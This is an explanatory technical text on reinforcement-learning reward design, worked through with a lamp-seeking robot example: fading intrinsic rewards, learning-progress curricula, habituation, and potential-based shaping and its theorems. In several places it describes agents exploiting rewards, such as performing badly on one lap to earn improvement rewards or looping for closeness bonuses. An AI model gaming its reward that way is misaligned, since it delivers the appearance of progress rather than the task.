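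This assumes the robot already knows what the lever is worth. If it has never pressed the lever and its estimate for pressing is zero, its estimate for staying keeps shrinking but never falls below zero. After 459 updates, the estimate for staying is still just under 0.2, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate will keep staying. Random moves may eventually lead it to press, but they could have done so before the reward was cut. A penalty works better because it lowers the estimate for staying below that of an action the robot hasn't tried.

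| New reward for each step of staying | Updates until the robot presses, if it knows the lever's value | Updates until the robot presses, if it has never tried the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | Never |
| 0 | 17 | Never |
| −1 | 11 | 110 |

### Rewards that fade as events become predictable

In these examples, the designer has to notice that the robot has mastered phototaxis and then change the reward. In 2004, Singh and colleagues proposed a reward that falls automatically as the agent gets better at predicting the event that earns it.

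The simulated agent has an eye and a hand, which it moves around a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey, and two blocks that turn music on and off. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on. Making it cry out takes 14 actions. The agent can't see the blocks' colours in the dark, so it has to turn on the light, find and press the block that starts the music, turn off the light again, and then kick the ball into the bell.

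The designers specified in advance that changes in light and sound were interesting. The first time the agent causes one of these events, it sets up a skill for causing it again, along with a model that predicts whether the skill will succeed. Each time the event happens, the agent gets this reward:

reward = τ × (1 − P)

Here τ is a constant that sets the size of the reward, and P is the model's prediction of the event just before it happened. The agent receives the full τ for an event it didn't expect at all.

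Suppose the lamp robot got a reward of this kind for arriving under the lamp, with τ at 2 and a learning rate of 0.5 for the prediction. Its first four arrivals would earn 2, 1.1, 0.65 and 0.43. The reward would level off at 0.2 instead of zero because the model discounts its predictions. With gamma at 0.9, even a certain event one step away has a P of only 0.9. The robot couldn't collect this reward by standing still, since only arriving counts as an event.

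In the playroom, the agent first switched the light on and off many times. As the reward for this faded, it moved on to harder events, and it learned the later skills fairly quickly because they used the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues also compared two agents that got an outside reward whenever the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the agent that also got the fading rewards learned the task much faster. This shows that the whole system worked, but not how much the fading contributed, because neither agent got constant rewards for light and sound.

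Barto and Şimşek explain in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* why intrinsic rewards should be temporary. They call a reward extrinsic if it belongs to a particular problem, and intrinsic if it helps an agent learn skills that are useful for many problems. Intrinsic rewards change the agent's problem, so it may pursue them at the expense of the original task. If they fade, the agent eventually returns to that task. A designer could give only intrinsic rewards in a first phase and only extrinsic rewards in a second, although Barto and Şimşek consider a strict separation unnecessary.

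However, a reward for unpredicted events won't fade if the events are random. If a light in the playroom flickered at random, the agent's predictions could never improve much, and it would keep getting rewards for watching the light. Barto and Şimşek also experimented with rewarding changes in the model instead of errors in its predictions. A model of a random event stops changing much once it accurately reflects how often the event happens, so this reward can fade even when the errors don't.

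### Paying for improvement

Paying for changes in the model is close to paying for learning progress, which is the rate at which the agent is improving. A simple version is:

learning progress = average error a while ago − average error now

A reward based on how fast the agent's errors shrink is near zero for a task the agent has mastered, because there are no errors left to remove. It is also near zero for a task that is impossible or still much too hard, because the errors are large but aren't shrinking. The reward is highest for tasks in between. Schmidhuber worked on rewards for curiosity and boredom in 1991, and Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner introduced the term "learning progress" in 2007.

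In the corridor, the number of steps per lap can be used in place of the error. When the robot learned from food alone with a learning rate of 1, its first three laps took 264, 221 and 182 steps on average, and every lap from the twelfth onward took 11. A reward equal to the number of steps saved compared with the previous lap would be 43 on the second lap, 39 on the third, and zero from the thirteenth onward.

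But if the designer rewards improvement and doesn't penalize getting worse, the robot can keep earning rewards by walking badly on one lap and well on the next. It is safer to use learning progress to choose what an agent practises. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues did this in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017). They trained neural networks on many prediction tasks, while a separate program chose each network's next task and was rewarded for the network's progress. The networks didn't receive this reward, so it gave them no incentive to do badly on purpose.

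The program repeats these steps:

1. It picks a task, usually one that has recently given high rewards.
2. It trains the network on examples from that task.
3. It measures the network's progress and divides by the time the examples took.
4. It rescales the result to between −1 and 1, and uses it to update its preferences among the tasks.

Graves and colleagues' simplest measure is prediction gain, the network's error on an example before training on it minus its error on the same example afterwards. This tends to overstate progress, because a network can improve on one example without improving on the task as a whole. They show that, to a close approximation, the average prediction gain equals true progress plus a term for how much the updates vary between examples. Prediction gain therefore favours the noisier of two tasks with equal progress. Measuring the gain on a fresh example from the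 same task removes this bias but makes the measurement less precise.

They also tried measures of how much information the network's weights had absorbed. One of these did best on a task with 169 versions, in which the network had to copy a sequence of up to 13 items up to 13 times. Training only on the hardest version failed completely. The network solved that version about twice as fast when the program chose tasks by the growth in information as when it chose them uniformly at random. The program first concentrated on short sequences with many repetitions, then on long sequences with few. The network also improved on versions that it rarely practised.

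The results were more mixed on 20 types of question that test simple reasoning. Prediction gain helped the network learn faster and complete more of the tasks, but the fresh-example version helped less. The other measures did about as well as random choice or worse, although one led to faster learning at first. Some measures were much worse than random choice on the copying task.

Graves and colleagues were surprised at how well choosing tasks at random worked. They suggest that the tasks on which the network is improving fastest already dominate its learning, and that random choice mainly wastes examples. This fits the corridor example, where the learning rule already ignored the mastered behaviour, so the designer could only save time.

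### Habituation and comparison

People get used to good things, and they also compare what they have with what they want. Dubey and colleagues tested whether either habit could help a Q-learning agent. They replaced the task's reward r with a combination of three terms:

reward for learning = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q(s, a)) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

The first term is the ordinary reward. The second is habituation, which subtracts what the agent already expects the action to bring. The third is comparison with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and judged each agent only by how much ordinary reward it collected over its lifetime.

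The agent had to find food in a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison, and sinkholes that were hard to leave. Food was worth 1 and poison −1. In one version of the task, the agent could stay at the food after finding it. In another, it moved to a random square each time it ate. In a third, the agent could stay, but the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. The scores are for the best agent of each type.

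| Task | Ordinary reward | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves to another corner | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Habituation alone made almost no difference when the food stayed in one place. The gap of 125 in the first row is small compared with the standard deviation of about 600 within each group. Habituation helped much more when the food moved, but even then comparison helped far more.

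Comparison subtracts the same number from every reward, however skilled the agent is, so it isn't really a way of lowering the reward for a behaviour once the agent has mastered it. Like the step penalty, it encourages exploration by giving negative values to squares without food.

Habituation does lower the reward as the agent learns, but its effect is easier to understand as a change in the discount factor. With a weight of 1 for habituation and 0 for the other terms, the prediction error is:

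r − Q(s, a) + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − Q(s, a)

This contains Q(s, a) twice, so the error is zero when:

Q(s, a) = ½ × r + ½γ × (highest Q in the next state)

These are the values that an ordinary Q-learning agent would learn if the designer halved both its rewards and its discount factor. Halving all the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, but halving the discount factor can. A lamp robot with a gamma of 0.9 would behave as if its gamma were 0.45. With a light bonus of 2, staying under the lamp would be worth 1.82 and pressing the lever 5.00, so this robot would press the lever even if the designer didn't change the bonus.

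The disadvantage is that the robot becomes short-sighted. From the dark end, the whole trip to the lamp and the food would be worth about 0.0025, so a tiny error in its estimates could send it the wrong way. The robot that could earn 6 by a route of three steps or 10 by a route of six would switch to the short route. This may be why habituation helped so little when the agent had to find its way back to the food from random squares. The best weight for habituation in that case was 0.1, the smallest that Dubey and colleagues tried.

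An agent benefits from forgetting quickly when the food moves. After the designer cuts the light bonus, the value of staying falls by 11% per update for the habituated robot, instead of 1%. Dubey and colleagues give a similar example with four squares and a gamma of 0.99. The value of the food square rises to 100 for an agent with the ordinary reward, but only to 1.04 for one with habituation and comparison. When the food moves away, the agent with the ordinary reward stays on the empty square for a long time because its estimate has to fall so far.

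Dubey and colleagues also let the aspiration level change over time, which lowers or raises every reward together. In a grid of 169 squares, the agent with comparison alone began to avoid the food, because eating sent it to squares with very negative values. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway through its life improved its results. (The aversion comes from estimates that are still changing. In a smaller example, the agent learned the right policy, lost it and then found it again.)

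In a different task, where the agent chose repeatedly among ten options with noisy rewards, it did better with a rising aspiration level. The best option was worth 1 on average. Over 5,000 choices, the agent collected 4,384 with the ordinary reward, 4,649 with a fixed aspiration level, and 4,796 with one that rose from 2 to 3.5 during the first 200 choices. When the options were nearly equal, comparing rewards with an aspiration level made no difference. So rewards should not always fall as the agent improves, even within this one set of experiments.

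### Learning the task before the finer points

Designers often want a robot to do a task smoothly and cheaply as well as successfully. If they penalise jerky movements from the start, the robot may learn to stand still, which avoids the penalties but gets nothing done. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, therefore used two stages. They divided the reward into a base reward for the task and an auxiliary reward for behaviour such as saving energy:

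reward = (1 − w) × base reward + w × auxiliary reward

In the first stage, w is zero, so the robot learns only from the base reward. Once its performance stops improving, w rises gradually to a target such as 0.25 or 0.5. The reward for the mastered task falls but never reaches zero, because the target is always below 1.

Freitag and colleagues compared this with training on the final reward from the start. They used two learning algorithms on 12 simulated control tasks, four robot-arm tasks, and a mobile robot that had to reach a destination.

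| Robots | Measure | Final reward from the start | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks | Base reward, out of 1 | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| Robot arms, with w at 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, averaged over three targets for w | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |

These are large improvements, although most results come from only three runs per setting. With a target of 0.75, however, the robot arms almost never succeeded under either method. Freitag and colleagues also mention that a three-stage curriculum was largely ineffective in an earlier study of autonomous trucks by a team that included Haghir Chehreghani.

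The timing of the change did not need to be exact. Switching after 250,000 steps was too early, but it still beat training on the final reward from the start. Switching after 500,000 or a million steps gave about the same results as the automatic rules. Cutting the base reward gradually was only slightly better than cutting it all at once.

The robots seem to have benefited mainly from learning the task before the penalties were added, rather than from a lower reward for what they had mastered. In an earlier version of the method, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024) kept the base reward at full strength and added the penalties in the second stage. This also worked much better than using the full reward, including penalties, from the start.

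The two formulas are also similar. Dividing the 2026 reward by 1 − w doesn't change the best policy, and it gives the base reward plus w / (1 − w) times the auxiliary reward. A target of 0.5 therefore sets the same task as adding the full auxiliary reward to the full base reward.

Both versions store the two kinds of reward for every step, so the learner can reuse old experience after the designer changes the reward. If the lamp robot also stored its steps under the lamp, it could replay them with a bonus of zero and make its 17 updates without spending any more time there.

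### Problems that a language model always solves

GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, already pays less for mastered problems. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Before any division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is:

advantage = 1 − share of right answers in the group

In a group of eight, a right answer has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one, 0.125 if seven are right, and zero if all eight are right. The advantage shrinks without the designer having to change the reward for a right answer. Singh and colleagues' reward of τ × (1 − P) follows the same pattern, with the prediction in place of the share of right answers.

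When a model gets all eight answers in a group right, the group provides no learning signal, even though the model still has to write every answer. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups. At 99%, this happens in 92% of groups, so the model learns from only about one group in 13.

Developers often drop such groups for this reason. The DAPO method, for example, keeps drawing prompts until it has filled a batch with groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This stops solved problems from diluting each update, but the model still spends time writing the discarded answers. Removing solved problems before training saves that time as well, but developers then have to test the model on them separately to see whether it can still solve them.

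### Whether the mastered behaviour survives

A behaviour can continue after its own reward is gone if a later reward depends on it. In the playroom, the agent kept switching the light on and off after the reward for doing so had faded, because it needed the light to find the block that starts the music. Similarly, the lamp robot needs phototaxis to reach its food. If it has learned about the lever, a step toward the lamp is still worth more than standing still after the designer removes the light bonus.

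If no later reward depends on the behaviour, its value declines toward zero. In psychology, extinction is the weakening of a behaviour after its reward stops. The lamp robot can keep walking to the lamp long after the value of doing so has almost disappeared, provided no other action looks better. Even a small penalty for the energy used in moving would eventually stop it.

In animals, a reward can also lose its effect while the trainer is still giving it. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which rats poked their snouts into a hole to turn on a light for five seconds. The rats poked most at the start of a session and less as it went on, and their poking partly recovered by the next session. They can't have been full, since they weren't eating anything. Fatigue doesn't explain the decline either, because moving the light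 to the back of the chamber made them poke more again.

Rats that got a light after every poke poked less than rats that got it about once every six minutes at most. Hungry animals working for food, by contrast, generally respond more when rewards are more frequent. Lloyd and colleagues argue that all rewards lose some of their effect with repetition, but that weak ones such as light lose it much faster than food does. On this view, giving a weak reward less often can keep it effective, while giving food less often tends to reduce the behaviour.

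This only loosely supports rewarding mastered behaviours less. The rats' interest in the light fell the more often they had recently seen it and recovered after a rest, whereas a skill normally lasts from one session to the next. Animals also differ from Q-learning agents when rewards stop. An animal that was rewarded only some of the time usually persists longer than one rewarded every time, while a Q-learning agent tends to give up sooner because it learns a lower value from the less frequent reward.

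An agent can also lose a skill because it is training on something else, which researchers call forgetting. An agent that stores its estimates in a table keeps the old ones for any states it doesn't visit. In a neural network, training on a new skill can damage an old one even if the designer leaves the old reward unchanged, because the two skills share weights.

A common precaution is to keep practising the old tasks occasionally. Graves and colleagues describe a popular method in which the learner moves to the next task once it reaches a set level of performance, but returns to earlier tasks with a fixed probability. Their own program spreads 5% of its choices evenly over all the tasks. This guarantees each of the 20 question types 0.25% of the training, but each of the 169 copying tasks only about 0.03%. A designer could also base the reward on the size of the change in performance, whether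 up or down, so that the program returns to a task when the network starts to forget it.

Another approach is to store the agent's skills separately from the values it uses to choose among them. In the playroom, the fading reward affects only the values used for choosing, not the separate set of values that each skill has. The agent can therefore lose interest in the light switch without forgetting how to use it.

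Ide, Mićović and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Faster Retraining*, used a similar separation for new goals that conflict with old skills. They first trained a simulated spacecraft to land, then added a bomb that sometimes appeared above the landing pad. They kept the original value network for normal landings and trained a second one for situations with the bomb, each with its own store of experience. They also trained a two-legged robot on easy ground, then retrained it on a mixture that included harder ground. The standard algorithm failed to master this task, and the version with two value networks did better. The second network protects only the old value estimates. A single network still chooses all the actions, so training for the new situations can change how the agent behaves in the old ones.

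## Paying for progress in a form that cancels out

A designer who lowers the reward for a mastered behaviour has to decide when, and the agent may be slow to adjust. Potential-based shaping avoids these problems because it takes back every extra reward later in the same run. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such rewards can't change which policy is best.

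The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, which rates how promising the state is. At each step, the agent gets the task's own reward plus this shaping reward:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here γ must be the agent's own discount factor. In the simplest version for the lamp robot, the lit square has a potential of p and every other square has a potential of 0. With gamma at 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

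| Move | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Step onto the lit square | 0.9p |
| Stay under the lamp | −0.1p |
| Step away from the lamp, or press the lever | −p |
| Any other move | 0 |

Pressing counts as leaving because it sends the robot back to the dark end. A successful press therefore earns 10 − p in total.

### Why the ranking of policies stays the same

Take any run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is:

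[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts it again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third subtracts that. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything in the middle cancels. After N steps, only two terms are left:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

As N grows, γᴺ shrinks to zero, so the first term does too as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. The total then approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run starts and not on what the agent does afterwards.

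Every policy's value from a given state therefore falls by the same amount, that state's potential. When outcomes depend on chance, the average value falls by that amount too. If one policy was worth 3 more than another, it still is, so the ranking can't change. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, points out that an agent that learns a near-optimal policy with the shaping rewards also has a near-optimal policy for the original task.

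The same sum shows that the robot can't profit from going round in a loop. Suppose it starts under the lamp:

| What the robot repeats | Discounted shaping reward for one round | Total if it repeats this forever |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | −0.1p | −p |
| Step away and come back | −p + 0.81p = −0.19p | −p |
| Press and walk back | −p + 0.314p = −0.686p | −p |

From any other square, the total is zero for every policy. Individual steps can still earn large rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Stepping onto the lit square earns 0.9p, but the robot loses all of it whether it leaves at once, leaves later, or stays forever.

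The light bonus of 2 per step made staying worth 20 and pressing only 16.97. With a potential of 20 instead, staying forever is worth −20 and the best policy is worth 14.57 − 20 = −5.43. The gap is 14.57, the same as it would be without any reward for light.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward for moving between states doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes the agent learn a worse policy. A designer who knows nothing about what the agent's actions do, or about the task's own rewards, therefore has no other added reward that is sure to be safe. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is safe too, but adds no guidance.)

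Some bonuses that aren't potential-based are also harmless. With a light bonus of 1 per step, the lamp robot's best policy is still to press the lever, as in the clipping example. But if the lever were five dark squares beyond the lamp, going for the food would be worth at most 7.96 to a robot under the lamp, compared with 10 for staying, so its best policy would be to stay. The designer therefore needs to know the layout to tell whether the light bonus is safe, while a potential-based bonus is safe in both corridors.

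Bahrpeyma makes the same point about the converse, which people sometimes take to mean that all useful shaping rewards must be potential-based. Researchers have found other safe forms by making extra assumptions.

### The first experiments

Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues tested two ways of choosing potentials. In the first test, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The agent got a reward of −1 per step, with no discounting.

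Since each attempted move makes about 0.8 squares of progress, a state's value is roughly minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues used this estimate as the potential, and also tried half of it.

| Potential | Total reward for a step nearer the goal | Total reward for a step further away |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half the estimate | −0.375 | −1.625 |
| Full estimate | 0.25 | −2.25 |

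In the second test, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal. The potential was based on how many flags it had collected:

Φ = −t × (5 − flags collected − 0.5) / 5

Here t is an estimate of how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, so the agent gets a shaping reward of 8 each time. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate.

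The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports "substantial reductions in learning time" with potentials based on distance and subgoals. But Zhou and colleagues' tiered rewards worked better on a similar task, so potentials aren't always the fastest option.

### A first guess instead of a lasting motive

Ng and colleagues' theorem shows that the shaping rewards don't change the best policy, but it doesn't cover how they affect the agent. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that giving these rewards to a tabular Q-learning agent has the same effect as changing its initial Q-value estimates.

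Imagine two robots with identical experiences. The shaped robot gets shaping rewards, and all its estimates start at zero. The unshaped robot gets only food, but its estimates in each state start at that state's potential. Wiewiora's claim is that the unshaped robot's estimates are always higher by exactly the potential:

unshaped Q(s, a) = shaped Q(s, a) + Φ(s)

This is true at the start. Suppose it is still true when both robots take action a in state s and arrive in state s′. The shaped robot's prediction error is:

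r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (highest shaped Q in s′) − shaped Q(s, a)

The unshaped robot's prediction error is:

r + γ × (highest unshaped Q in s′) − unshaped Q(s, a)

By assumption, the highest unshaped Q in s′ is the highest shaped Q plus Φ(s′), and the unshaped Q(s, a) is the shaped one plus Φ(s). Substituting these into the second error gives the first. Both robots therefore change their estimates by the same amount, so the claim still holds after this update and, by induction, after every update.

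The two robots also behave identically if they choose actions based only on the differences between their estimates on a square. Adding the same number to all four estimates doesn't change those differences. Most common rules for choosing actions work this way, including softmax and usually picking the action with the highest estimate but occasionally moving at random.

So rewarding the lamp robot with a potential of p under the lamp is the same as starting its four estimates there at p. That starting value is a first guess about how good the lit square is, and experience gradually corrects it. If the designer stopped providing food, a robot with a light bonus would still have a reason to visit the lamp, but a robot with a potential would eventually have none, even though it would still get 0.9p each time it arrived.

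Wiewiora concludes that the designer of an agent with a table should set the starting estimates and leave the rewards unchanged, as Sutton and Barto also advise. Starting estimates can also favour a particular action before the robot has tried it, which a potential can't do because it assigns values to squares, not to the actions on them.

### Choosing the potential

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not how soon the agent will find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which proposes using a language model to supply the potential, warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow.

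A natural choice is the true value of each state, if the designer can estimate it. Every correct action then has a total value of zero, and every wrong action a negative one. Another choice for the corridor is to count squares from the dark end, so that the potential rises from 0 to 10 at the lamp. Here is how long the robot takes on average to press the lever for the first time, with a learning rate of 0.5 and all estimates starting at zero:

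| Potential | Steps to the first press |
|---|---|
| None | 264 |
| p under the lamp, 0 elsewhere | 223 |
| True value of each square | 38.8 |
| Number of squares from the dark end | 34.5 |

The single potential gives a reward only under the lamp, so it doesn't shorten the walk there, but after reaching the lamp the robot needs only 3 more steps instead of 44. Surprisingly, counting squares works slightly better than using the true values. With the true values, a correct step gets no reward, so its estimate stays at zero and the robot can't distinguish it from actions it hasn't tried.

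Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this problem in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and recommend starting all estimates slightly below zero when the potential is the true value. The first correct step then raises its own estimate above the rest, and the lamp robot's average falls to 32.5 steps. In their own test on a 25-by-25 grid, with true values as potentials, agents whose estimates started at −1 or 1 hadn't learned the best route after 100,000 steps. Those that started at zero learned it quickly but took longer to settle.

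More generally, the first update raises an estimate only if the total reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. If the lamp robot's estimates all start at 10, that threshold is 1. With the potential that counts squares, the first step toward the lamp gives a reward of 0.9, so the robot lowers its estimate for the right action.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state that doesn't end the task:

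constant = [(1 − γ) × starting estimate − usual reward per step] / (γ − 1)

For the lamp robot, this is 1 / (−0.1) = −10. The potential then ranges from −10 at the dark end to 0 at the lamp, and the first step toward the lamp gives a reward of 1.9. The squares keep the same order, but the robot now raises its estimate for the right action.

Müller and Kudenko tried three starting estimates in a grid task with a reward only at the goal. For each estimate, only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. The constant also mattered for a neural network learning to drive a car out of a valley, where the car had to rock back and forth to build up speed. The potential was the car's speed, and the task's reward was −1 per step. Only two of the constants they tried let the network solve the task reliably, and the one that exactly cancelled the −1 worked best.

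A constant doesn't help with steps that make too little progress. In the corridor, a step from square k to square k + 1 gives an extra reward of 0.9(k + 1) − k. This is 0.9 at the dark end but zero on the last step to the lamp, and if the corridor were one square longer, it would be −0.1 on the last step. Discounting removes a tenth of the potential at every step, and this eventually exceeds the gain from moving one square. Negative potentials have the opposite fault, since they can reward the robot for standing still or even for a small step back. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially. Every step forward gives a positive extra reward if each square's potential is more than 1/0.9 times the previous one.

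Making the potential too large also slows learning. Suppose the lit square's potential is 1,000, the robot can only stay or press there, and its learning rate is 0.1. The robot behaves as if its estimate for staying started at 1,000 and fell by 1% with each update, so the estimate takes roughly 420 updates to fall below the true value of pressing.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the robot improves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the agent pays back the same potential that it received:

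shaping reward = γ × (new state's potential on arrival) − (old state's potential when the agent arrived there)

Suppose the robot steps onto the lit square when its potential is 10, and receives a reward of 9. The designer then cuts the potential to 4 while the robot stays for one step and then leaves. Under the rule, the reward is 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4 for staying and −4 for leaving, so the discounted total is 9 − 5.76 − 3.24 = 0. If the designer used the new potential for both terms, the reward for staying would be only −0.4, and the robot would gain a discounted total of 5.40 just for stepping on and off the square.

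This lets the designer safely fade out a reward for phototaxis. It also breaks Wiewiora's equivalence, because no set of starting estimates can include later changes.

Devlin and Kudenko tested an extreme case in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the square got a new random potential between 0 and 50. For another group of agents, the upper limit was the square's distance from the goal, which encouraged them to move away from it. The potentials never settled, but the agents still learned the 41-step route. They learned it more slowly than agents without shaping, as expected from potentials that carried no useful information.

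Researchers now use this result to improve potentials automatically. For example, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text, and keeps revising the potential throughout training.

### Where an episode stops

The proof assumed that the leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinks to zero. In a task that ends after N steps, it doesn't. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can reverse the agent's preference between two exits:

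| Exit | Task reward | Potential | Total reward for entering, with gamma at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 |

The agent should take the second exit, but it learns to take the first. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, so that the agent gives back whatever potential it has accumulated.

A related method converts other bonuses into a safe form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), earlier versions of this method in effect let the agent collect its bonuses during the episode, then subtracted them all on the last step.

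Setting the final potential to zero can also cause trouble if the other potentials are negative, because ending an episode anywhere then brings a large positive reward. In one of Müller and Kudenko's grid tasks, some agents kept returning to the square where a time limit had cut them off. The theorem guarantees that the goal was still the better choice in the long run, but these agents didn't find it within the training time.

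### Potentials with neural networks

Wiewiora's proof assumes that the agent stores its values in a table, and he left open what happens when states are continuous. Neural networks also often learn from stored steps, which makes potentials that change harder to use. Bahrpeyma warns against updating only the new state's potential in a stored step, because the terms then no longer cancel. Recalculating both states' potentials with the current function is valid at that moment, but each revision slightly changes the task the network has to learn.

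Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested fixed potentials with networks that could see only part of their surroundings. In one task, the agent had to cross a small grid through the single opening in a line of lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around the lava. A third group got a simpler bonus that rewarded getting closer in a straight line but didn't penalise moving away. There were ten runs for each combination, and these are the results when the agent could see an area of 7 by 7 squares:

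| Extra reward | Average success rate during training | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer | 0% | 7.7% |

The bonus let the agent gain reward by going back and forth, much as a similar bonus once led an agent to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. The shortest-path potential led the agent to the opening, while the straight-line potential often led it toward the lava. With ten runs per method, the advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was only just statistically significant, but it was clearer when the agent could see only a 5-by-5 block of squares.

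The extra deaths happen because lava ends the episode, and the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. The potentials ran from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore gave a shaping reward of 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Dying and reaching the goal bring the same total shaping reward over a whole episode, so the agent eventually learns to prefer the goal. But it dies more often before then, which matters if the agent is a real robot.

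In an easier task with a wall instead of lava, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view never learned the task and moved in loops. All 10 agents without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the negative potentials were rewarding the agents for standing still, so they added a constant to penalize it. Two of 10 agents still failed. One remaining explanation is that the network has to predict value minus potential, and the potential depends on parts of the map that the agent can't see.

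## When a reward for a means replaces the end

Unlike a potential, a plain bonus for being under the lamp can change the best policy. Designers who reward primitive behaviours disagree with those who reward only the goal about how serious this risk is. In the corridor, we can calculate exactly where the risk begins.

### The largest safe light bonus

Suppose the robot gets b for each step that ends under the lamp and R for food, and that after a press it needs n steps to get back to the lamp. If it stays under the lamp forever, it collects b at every step:

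value of staying = b / (1 − γ)

If it presses, it gets R at once and walks for n steps, the last of which earns b. It is then under the lamp again, n + 1 steps after it started, and can repeat the lap:

value of pressing = R + γⁿb + γⁿ⁺¹ × value of pressing = (R + γⁿb) / (1 − γⁿ⁺¹)

Staying is worth more than pressing when:

b > R(1 − γ) / (1 − γⁿ)

With food worth 10, a ten-step walk and a gamma of 0.9, the limit on the bonus is 1.54. At a bonus of 1.5, pressing is worth 15.34 and staying 15.00, so the best policy brings food every eleven steps. At 1.6, pressing is worth 15.39 and staying 16.00, so the best policy brings no food. The best policy switches abruptly at the limit, so a designer who raises the bonus gradually sees no change in it before the food stops.

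The formula holds because the robot misses n bonuses with each press, one for the press itself and one for every step of the walk back except the last. For a ten-step walk, the missed bonuses add up to 6.51b after discounting, so the food has to be worth more than that.

The limit is higher if the designer rewards the robot only for arriving under the lamp, not for staying there. The robot can still collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping out of the light and back in, which is worth γb / (1 − γ²), or 4.74b. In the corridor, this is worth more than pressing if b is more than about 3.45.

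| Steps back to the lamp | Largest safe bonus for every step under the lamp | Largest safe bonus for arrivals only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | No limit |
| 2 | 5.26 | 21.11 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 11.11 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.45 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 2.44 |

The limit in the middle column is never above 10, because the robot misses at least one bonus on every trip. If the bonus for being under the lamp is larger than the food reward, the robot should always stay there, however close to the lamp the lever leaves it. An arrival bonus can safely exceed the food reward only when the walk back is three steps or fewer.

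A more far-sighted robot is easier to distract. In the ten-step corridor, the limit on the bonus for each step under the lamp is 5.0 with gamma at 0.5 and 1.05 with gamma at 0.99. The far-sighted robot gives more weight to the bonuses it would miss on the way back, while the food arrives immediately, so gamma doesn't change the food's value.

These limits apply to the best policy, but a much smaller bonus can keep a robot from finding it. Suppose the robot always takes the action with the highest estimate, and all its estimates start at zero. When it first reaches the lamp, it picks one of its four actions at random. If it presses the lever, it finds the food. If it stays put, or tries to walk further toward the lamp and can't, it gets another bonus and never tries anything else. If it steps away, it goes back and forth between the two squares, because the neighbouring square already has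 a positive estimate. Three robots in four therefore never press the lever, even with a bonus of 0.01.

Occasional random moves solve this. With a bonus of 0.01, one accidental press is enough, because it raises the estimate for pressing to 5 at a learning rate of 0.5. With a bonus of 1, the estimate for staying will usually have risen most of the way to 10 before the first accidental press, so the robot needs several of them.

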